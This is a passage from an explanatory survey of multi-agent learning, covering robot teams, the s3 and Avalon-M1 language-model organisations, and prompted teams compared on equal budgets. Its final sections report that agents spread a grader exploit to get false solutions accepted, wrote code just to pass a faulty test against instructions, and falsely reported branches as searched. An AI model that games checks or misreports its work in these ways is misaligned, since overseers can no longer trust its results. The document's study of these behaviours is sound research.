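Which method scores higher can depend on the length of the task sequence. With 10 easy kitchens, standard EWC scored 1.60 and Online EWC 1.55, but with 100 they scored 0.23 and 1.45. Standard EWC adds a new penalty for every task until the network can barely change, whereas Online EWC lets old penalties fade.

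Tomilin and colleagues also varied the number of cooks, using Online EWC:

| Cooks | Score, easy kitchens | Forgetting, easy | Score, medium kitchens | Forgetting, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.21 | 1.43 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 1.03 | 0.69 |

They conclude that continual learning gets harder with every added agent. The results support a weaker claim, since two cooks forgot less than one did, and five forgot less than four did in the medium kitchens. Four or five cooks in medium kitchens still forgot far more than smaller teams did, but the kitchens didn't grow with the team, so crowding may explain part of the decline.

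Some of what the teams forgot may have been individual skill rather than coordination. Molinghen and colleagues point out that MEAL includes no check that a kitchen requires cooperation, and in the easy kitchens one cook can often do everything alone.

The network was also given the identity of the kitchen it was in and had a separate output layer for each one. Without the separate layers, scores fell to about a third. An operator using this approach would have to tell the robots which floor plan applied, and the robots would have no output layer for a plan they had never trained on. Newer methods for teams are designed to be more flexible. For example, RPG uses a network that generates a policy for each task, and COMAD (2026) builds a growing library of coordination skills from recorded data.

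## Language-model agents trained as a team

A language-model agent reads its task, the results of its tool calls and other agents' messages, and it acts by writing text. Its history is limited to what fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Several copies of one model working on a problem are therefore a team with a shared policy in which each agent has only a partial view, and they have the same difficulties as a fleet of robots. They duplicate each other's work, and a shared reward doesn't show which of them contributed. Each message also uses up tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write, and leaves fewer for thinking.

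Most teams of language-model agents are only prompted. A designer writes instructions that assign roles or put one agent, the orchestrator, in charge of handing out work, and the team's performance doesn't change the model's weights. An intermediate approach trains the orchestrator and keeps its helpers frozen. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2.5 chose this approach because of ambiguous credit assignment and instability. In joint training, all the agents learn from the team's result, which is multi-agent reinforcement learning in the full sense.

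### Eight attempts by the whole team

*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trains n copies of one small model with no leader, roles or turn order. The agents work at the same time, each with its own history, its own copy of the task and a limit $L$ of 8,192 tokens. An agent can message one teammate or all of them, and it decides when to read its own messages. It never sees the others' reasoning. It is notified of a new message when it finishes its current stretch of text, which is at most 1,024 tokens, so no agent has to wait for a slow teammate. The agents get random names in every episode, which prevents conventions such as "agent 1 leads".

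The whole team receives one reward:

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \times \frac{\text{tokens the team generated}}{nL}\right).$$

$S$ is 1 if at least one agent finds the right answer and 0 otherwise. A successful team that uses half its allowance earns 0.875, one that uses all of it earns 0.75, and a failed team earns 0. Only the best answer counts, so a larger team doesn't earn more just because more of its members are right.

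The method makes no attempt to work out which agent deserves the credit. Eight teams try each problem separately, and team $g$ gets the advantage

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two teams earn 0.9 and six earn nothing, the mean is 0.225 and the standard deviation is 0.39, so the successful teams get 1.7 and the others −0.6. That number applies to every token that any member of the team wrote, including messages and private reasoning. An agent that contributed nothing to a success gets the same reinforcement as the one that found the answer. Over many problems, behaviour that is equally common in successful and failed teams cancels out.

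This is the same problem as the noisy shared reward in the warehouse, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that each agent's learning signal gets noisier as the team grows. They trained only teams of four, then ran the same policies with up to sixteen agents.

### Combining information and searching

Their two tasks scale in opposite ways. In information aggregation, each agent receives one private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the complete list in ascending order. Suppose each transfer of a number to a given agent succeeds independently with probability $q$, which covers sending, reading and recording it correctly. That agent needs $n-1$ transfers, so it gets the whole list with probability $q^{n-1}$. Any of the n agents could be the one that succeeds, which gives the team a chance of at most

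$$P_{\text{coord}}(n) \le \min\left(1,\ n\,q^{n-1}\right).$$

In decentralised exploration, the agents look for the exit of a maze with 27 possible end points. Each agent has its own copy of the same maze, and one agent reaching the exit is enough. If a lone agent succeeds with probability $p$, then n agents that never communicate succeed with probability

$$P_{\text{search}}(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

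| Agents | One recipient gets every number, $q = 0.95$ | At least one independent search succeeds, $p = 0.35$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.46 | 0.999 |

A team of sixteen agents would have to cut its failure rate per transfer from 5% to about 1% to keep the 0.86. The bound for the whole team is much looser. With $q = 0.95$, it equals 1 at four and sixteen agents and drops below 1 only with 89 or more.

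In the maze, extra agents help even if they ignore each other. A trained team therefore has to beat the same number of independent attempts, a comparison known as best-of-n. For this comparison, Jha and colleagues trained a solo policy on the same problems, with the same number of agent runs per update and the same token limit per agent.

### What the teams learned

On information aggregation, the trained teams of four succeeded 93% of the time. Teams that learned by imitating their own successful attempts reached 35%, and teams whose agents were each rewarded only for their own correct list reached 13%. The table shows how far the trained teams were ahead, in percentage points, when they ran at other sizes without retraining:

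| Agents | Aggregation: lead over imitation | Maze: lead over independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | not reported | 4.7 |
| 4 | 58 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 80 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 53 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 18 | −1.6 |
| 16 | all methods did badly | 0.0 |

Under the formula, a constant $q$ that gives 93% success at aggregation with four agents would give about 80% with eight, but the trained teams reached only about 55%. Transfers must therefore have become less reliable as the number of messages grew. Late in training, most of the remaining failures came from agents that had received every number but wrote one down wrongly, and a longer list gives them more chances to make that mistake.

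The teams of four settled on a routine in which each agent announced its number to everyone once, before reading anything. They started from the base model without demonstrations, so they learned the routine from the reward. But the prompt contained an example of such an announcement, and some messages still repeated its wording at the end of training.

When agents were rewarded individually, they stopped sending messages, because sending a number helps only the other agents and each agent does better by waiting. Late in training, agents that never sent a message were correct 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did, but teams with a silent member succeeded less often. The same conflict of interest makes people underpay for public goods, and a shared reward removes it.

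The maze results were different. Teams of four found the exit in 90% of mazes, compared with 80% for four independent attempts, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the teams' lead was 7 points and remained significant after correction. With eight or more agents, independent search succeeds so often that teams can improve on it only slightly.

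Communication mattered much more there than the shared reward. Without messages, the same kind of team had a success rate 19 percentage points lower, and its members explored the same rooms far more often. Every agent sees the doors in the same order, so agents with similar habits all start with the first door, and a team that can't communicate often fails when the exit is behind the third. Agents with individual rewards did just as well as those with a shared reward (91%), since a teammate's report of a dead end also helps the agent that reads it.

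The team skills in the maze also came largely from imitation. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on scripted searches in which explorers claimed branches and reported dead ends. This training alone brought the teams to 85%. Teams trained without the scripted examples reached only 14%, about the same as solo agents.

Messages could also do harm. Some agents reported a branch as fully searched after seeing only part of it. Teams in which an agent read a false report about the branch containing the exit succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for the other teams.

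These results come from two tasks, models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and one training run per condition. The averages are over six random seeds, but the seeds change only the evaluation, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

### A trained organisation with a chief executive

Zarov and colleagues use the same kind of flat credit with a much larger model, the 120-billion-parameter Avalon-M1-Mini. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. They share files and a message board, and every token in the organisation gets the same advantage. Training covered 147 environments and limited the time per task, so an organisation can earn more by working in parallel.

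With eight hires, the trained model beat its own single-agent score on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The largest gain, from 23.8% to 39.0%, was on a test of olympiad-style proofs. The organisation did worse than the single agent on two of the three software benchmarks. Two models not trained as organisations, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, each scored lower with the same set-up than without it on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. Nemotron was built on the same base model as the trained model, so training seems to determine whether the organisation improves or worsens performance, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

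A single agent given the same number of tokens to keep thinking recovered about four fifths of the gain, and eight independent attempts with a selector reached similar average scores. The organisation's advantage was speed. The researchers estimate that it finished about three times as fast as the single agent and nearly twice as fast as the independent attempts. They did not train a single-agent model on the same environments, so the comparison is less strict than the one in the maze.

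### Prompted teams on an equal budget

Comparisons with a single short attempt make prompted teams look better than they are. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one attempt by a single model. In 53 of them, the team no longer led when compared with a baseline that combined several attempts. In one of the nine studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, but a majority vote over five separate answers was right 74.7% of the time and used less computation than the debate.

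The difference in cost grows quickly with n. In a debate of $T$ rounds where each agent reads the others' latest answers, the tokens would pay for

$$nT + (T-1)\,n(n-1)\,r$$

independent attempts, where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. With two rounds and $r = 0.5$, five agents cost as much as 20 attempts and ten agents as much as 65.

*PACE* also proves that if all agents have the same information, exchanging messages can't add any. Debate can still help by prompting more computation, but so can letting a single agent think longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that link several facts, when both had the same number of thinking tokens. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) describes the underlying trade-off between thinking and reading. In a large debating group,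 most of the token budget goes to reading other agents' messages. The aggregation task in s3 is different because each agent holds information the others lack.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest test of prompted teams, with 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They compared one agent with four types of team: agents that work separately, agents that debate, an orchestrator with workers, and an orchestrator whose workers can also talk to each other. These are average success rates:

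| Task | Single agent | Best type of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Web browsing | 32% | 35% |
| Workplace tasks | 63% | 66% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% |
| Fixing software issues | 52% | 51% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 57% | 35% |

The teams lost on two tasks even when the best of the four team types was picked after seeing the results, which favours the teams. Financial analysis splits naturally into separate enquiries, such as reading company filings and following the news. In the planning game, each step depends on the last, and one team used up its budget discussing a job that a single agent could finish in three moves.

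Kim and colleagues also estimate that using a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on a regression term that they consider only suggestive after accounting for having just six benchmarks.

They fit the number of reasoning turns a team takes as

$$2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724},$$

which gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten. If a team had 4,800 reasoning tokens, the study's average, that would leave about 200 per turn with three agents and 30 with ten. But most of the teams had no more than four agents, and a few runs went up to nine, so the figure for ten is an extrapolation. In those larger runs, one model did best with seven agents and a stronger one with fewer. The models are also from 2025, and the limits may differ for current ones.

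Equal budgets are hard to enforce. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens on average and describe no limit during an episode. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that prompted software teams used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents. This measures token use, so it doesn't show which team size produces the best software.

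Some of these losses come from poor communication that training might fix, as when the maze partners in the earlier study read coordinates in opposite orders. No study has yet trained a model for teamwork and compared it with a prompted copy of the same model across the range of tasks Kim and colleagues used.

### Runs with thousands of agents

The largest runs of 2026 used far more agents than these teams. OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once in the group that found its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's counts, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes, the work on that problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens over roughly 88 hours. That is about one message per 48,000 tokens, so the agents spent nearly all their output on their own work. One broadcast from each agent to all the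 others would have required about 100 million deliveries.

The proof shows that a group of this size can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. To find out how much the messages contributed, OpenAI would have to give agents working separately the same total of 130 billion tokens.

Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 open problems, with a shared library of findings and direct messages between agents. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes its account of what went wrong. After about an hour the group had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the exploit had spread through the library, and the group had used it to get the grader to accept false solutions to the other 34. Some agents were reluctant to use it at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

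### Cheating that spreads without training

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

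Marking the cheat as rejected helped less than one might expect. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. One likely reason is that agents can learn a working method from the record, as well as seeing it as a sign of approval.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each containing one agent that always cheated. Every agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters was 12% instead of 30%. The timing of warnings mattered in the smaller teams, where 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat after a warning, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

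These agents' weights were fixed, so each policy remained the same function of the agent's history. The instability arose because the shared record changed that history, and behaviour with it, not because teammates were still learning. An operator who tests a model alone, or in a small honest team, may therefore get a poor idea of how it behaves in a large team.

Vaid found the effect in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. The network experiments used only one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and one kind of task. When those networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.
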